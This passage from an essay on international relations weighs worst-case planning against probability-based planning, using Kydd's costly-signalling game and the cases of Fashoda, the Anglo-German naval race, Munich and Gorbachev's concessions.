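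Britain and France each have nuclear weapons that could destroy the other's cities, yet neither treats the other's missiles as it treated Soviet ones. This fits much better with states planning for probable attacks than with states planning for every possible one. Mearsheimer can reply that American forces in Europe have suppressed old rivalries. That explains why the probability of war is low, but a state that responded only to possibility would still arm against its neighbour.

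Planning on the probability of war, rather than the worst case, corrects only the planner's pessimism. Brooks emphasises influences on that probability such as technology, geography and economics, which a single act of restraint would hardly alter. A planner could estimate the probability from these influences and still assume that its own conduct doesn't change it, like the averaging agent with a fixed belief of 0.6.

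### How a costly gesture reassures

Andrew Kydd disputes the claim that states can't learn enough about one another's intentions. His argument in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) rests on the difference between how much an aggressor loses by making a gesture and how much a state that wants only security loses by making the same one. The two-round game that Yoder and Haynes tested illustrates this. As before, t is the probability that the other player is benign, and α is the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's.

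A hostile player that cooperates in the first round earns α less than if it had defected, whatever the other player does. But it gains the trust of a benign partner, whom it can exploit in the second round for a payoff of 2. A partner is benign with probability t, so the expected gain is 2t. Cooperating first therefore lowers the hostile player's expected payoff if α is greater than 2t.

A benign player that cooperates loses α if its partner defects but gains α if its partner cooperates, because it prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of its partner. Its average loss is therefore α(1 − 2t), and its expected prize from mutual cooperation in the second round is also 2t.

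With t at 0.2 and α at 0.5, the prize is 0.4 for both. The gesture lowers a hostile player's payoff by 0.5 and a benign player's by only 0.3, so only the benign player makes it. A partner who understands this and sees the gesture can raise its estimated probability that the player is benign from 0.2 to 1.

In this game, an aggressor could make the gesture but would lose by doing so. A planner that prepares for the worst possible aggressor needs stronger proof. If a hostile player cared 50% more about the second round, its prize would be 0.6 and it would bluff. Higher stakes would expose this aggressor, but the planner can always imagine a more patient one, so it still plans for the worst possible aggressor whatever it observes.

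A gesture may still help a worst-case planner if it reduces what the other side can do. If a neighbour dismantles its tanks, it limits the damage its worst possible attack could do, much as insurance limited the worst loss in the arming game. The planner values this reduction but infers nothing about the neighbour's reasons for making it.

The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, was a poor test of Soviet intentions. Some Americans reasoned that a frightened Soviet Union would find the plan's guarantees adequate, so a refusal would show that it wanted expansion rather than security. Jervis, in retrospect, rejects this reasoning. A frightened Soviet Union also had reason to refuse, because the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, so a refusal could not show which of the two it wanted.

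Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) models states that may build arms, change alliances or strike first when they come to see an adversary as hostile. In this model, what adversaries say can change how others perceive their intentions, even though saying it carries no direct penalty.

### Reading intentions from the record

Historians have archival evidence that the leaders of the time lacked, but they too have to infer intentions. Jervis points out that their conclusion may depend on how far back they trace a motive. Some historians now think that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which makes his motive look offensive. But if he cared about Berlin because he was afraid for East Germany and afraid of a nuclear-armed West Germany, his motive looks defensive.

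To find out whether a state's hostility was a response to others' conduct, historians also have to judge how the state would have behaved if others had treated it differently, which no archive records. A change of policy sometimes provides a rough comparison, but other things usually change at the same time.

The choice of cases also skews the evidence. Wars and famous crises are studied far more than the quiet years in which restraint may have worked. The four cases below are well known partly because people have used them to argue for firmness or conciliation. They can show that a state's hostility sometimes depends on its rival's conduct and sometimes does not, but they cannot show how often each happens.

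Historical cases do not offer a comparison between minimax planners and others, because governments rarely follow a pure worst-case rule. During the Cold War, the American government prepared for a Soviet nuclear attack, although according to Jervis most of the American elite believed that war was practically impossible. In the Cuban missile crisis, neither side pressed for everything it might have won. The historical record is therefore better evidence of how counterparts respond than of what a minimax government would have done.

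### Fashoda, 1898

In July 1898, a French expedition of little more than a hundred soldiers occupied Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. France hoped to reopen the question of Britain's control of Egypt. General Kitchener arrived in September with a much larger force. The British government refused to bargain until the French left, and it prepared its fleet for war. In November, France ordered the expedition to withdraw. Less than six years later, the two countries signed the Entente Cordiale.

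Supporters of deterrence can point out that Britain's serious threat led to neither war nor a lasting spiral of hostility. France backed down partly because it was weaker at sea and because the Dreyfus affair, the wrongful conviction of a Jewish officer, had thrown its politics into turmoil. Théophile Delcassé, the French foreign minister, complained that France had only arguments while Britain had troops.

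The threat of 1898 changed French actions within weeks, but it is less clear that firmness changed what France wanted. Anglo-French relations remained bitter for some years after the withdrawal. French aims became friendlier later, alongside the concessions of 1904, when France accepted Britain's position in Egypt and Britain gave France a free hand in Morocco. By then both governments also had reason to worry about Germany.

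French hostility therefore changed in response to Britain's conduct, and the timing is the best evidence for this. But Fashoda does not show that threats alone improve relations, because the threat, the bargain and the fear of Germany all contributed. The threat was also narrow. Britain demanded one fort and left France itself secure, so the French had little reason to fear that they would be next. Kitchener raised the Egyptian flag near the fort instead of the British one, to spare French feelings.

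### Anglo-German rivalry before 1914

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Admiral Tirpitz, who directed the programme, expected that a strong enough fleet would deter Britain from risking a war and make it more open to concessions. Instead, Britain built more battleships and settled its disputes with France and Russia. Members of the British government had sought an alliance with Germany as late as 1901, and the German fleet did much to turn Britain hostile.

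Van Evera traces the German error to a false belief that threatened states usually give in. He adds that Kaiser Wilhelm II did not understand Britain's interest in preventing any one state from dominating Europe. Tirpitz had counted on his ships to change British conduct, rather than planning for the worst Britain could do, but he got the direction of the change wrong.

It is harder to say whether Britain could have changed German aims. In a memorandum of January 1907, Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, suggested that Germany might be deliberately seeking supremacy or that its policy might be drifting without a clear plan. He argued that Britain did not need to decide between these theories, because an unplanned growth of German power could prove just as dangerous.

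Crowe's argument comes close to worst-case reasoning because he set intentions aside and planned against capabilities. But he did not want Britain to oppose every German gain, and he welcomed peaceful competition. Thomas Sanderson, a retired head of the Foreign Office, replied by applying the same scrutiny to Britain. He suggested that to foreigners the British Empire must look like a giant sprawled across the globe, screaming whenever anyone came near its swollen fingers and toes.

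Historians still disagree about Germany's aims. Jervis credits the historian Fritz Fischer with showing that Germany's domestic politics made conciliation difficult or even unlikely to succeed. Fischer's critics object that some of his strongest evidence, a list of war aims from September 1914, was written after the fighting began. Glaser notes that even proof that Germany wanted war would not refute the spiral model unless critics also showed that insecurity was not the reason.

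The last years before the war provide a partial test. From 1912, Britain and Germany cooperated in the Balkans, and the naval race eased. Sean Lynn-Jones, whose study Glaser cites, argues that this improvement encouraged German leaders to hope that Britain would stay out of a European war. Relations responded to conciliation, but conciliation may also have weakened deterrence. Germany also had to spend more on its army during these years, which could explain the slower naval building even if its attitude to Britain had not changed. German hostility seems to have been partly responsive, but nobody has been able to establish how much.

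### The appeasement of Hitler

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler had called it his last territorial demand in Europe. Six months later he occupied Prague, and in September 1939 he invaded Poland.

Hitler is the clearest case of fixed hostility, partly because the evidence of his aims predates the concession at Munich. Notes of a meeting in November 1937 record him telling his senior commanders that he intended to take Austria and Czechoslovakia by force. Concessions did not reduce those aims. Jervis concludes that Hitler was truly belligerent and that only force could have stopped him. Jervis also thinks A. J. P. Taylor was largely wrong to portray Hitler as a more ordinary statesman and opportunist.

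Jervis also doubts the usual lesson of Munich, that firmness would have kept the peace. He thinks that deterrence was probably impossible, unless Allied resolve had led Germans to overthrow Hitler, but that it would have been better to fight earlier. Munich therefore supports worst-case planning more than it supports the deterrence model. Arms were valuable because they would reduce the damage of an attack, which is the only value a minimax agent sees in them.

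How others treated Hitler did affect when he acted. According to surviving notes, he told his generals in August 1939 that he had seen at Munich how feeble his opponents were. Munich also made him stronger, because Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications along with the territory it ceded. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout warns against concessions of this kind because an aggressor can use the resources it gains to take things that were previously beyond its reach.

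Defenders of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, argue that Britain was in no condition to fight in 1938 and that he was buying time to rearm. But Germany was rearming as well, and it gained Czech weapons and factories. Jervis cites research showing that Chamberlain recognised Germany as a threat and misjudged how extreme Hitler was, not what kind of man he was. A policy of restraint abroad and rapid rearmament at home would also fit a government unsure whether its counterpart's hostility was fixed.

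### Soviet concessions under Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985 and soon tried to persuade the West that his country was no threat. That August he stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but it declined. In Kydd's terms, the gesture was too small to reassure the West, because an aggressor could also have stopped testing and resumed later.

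The Soviet Union then made larger gestures. In a 1987 treaty, it agreed to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The next year, he let the communist governments there fall. Kydd treats these steps as his main example of costly reassurance. An aggressor would have been very reluctant to give up the positions from which it could attack Western Europe.

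The sequence of events supports the claim that Western hostility responded to Soviet conduct. President Bush's administration was still cautious in early 1989 and spent months reviewing its policy. By the end of the year, after the revolutions in Eastern Europe, it was working with Gorbachev. The withdrawal of Soviet tanks had also reduced the damage an attack could do, so a pure worst-case planner could have made some of this change too. But American leaders became less afraid of the Soviet Union even though it still had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States.

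Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline left the Soviet Union little choice but to retreat. If so, its concessions reveal less about its intentions, because a struggling aggressor might also have cut its forces to save money and recover. That could explain the smaller army, but it does not explain well why the Soviet Union gave up Eastern Europe, which an aggressor that meant to resume its aggression later would have tried hard to keep.

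Scholars also disagree about what changed the Soviet Union. Jervis reports that Raymond Garthoff attributes the change almost entirely to domestic causes, while Richard Pipes credits Western hard-liners. Matthew Evangelista, in a paper that Glaser cites, argues that Western Europeans who favoured purely defensive forces influenced Soviet reformers and, through them, Gorbachev's policy. In this case, the evidence that Soviet restraint calmed the West is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Western policy, firm or conciliatory, calmed the Soviet Union.

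Gorbachev's concessions made the West less afraid of the Soviet Union but also more ambitious. Historians who blame American expansionism for the Cold War argue that the United States met these concessions with further demands. Jervis disagrees with their account of American aims in general but accepts it for the Cold War's final years. Until then, American officials would gladly have given up the chance of further gains in return for security. Once victory was in sight, they wanted more.
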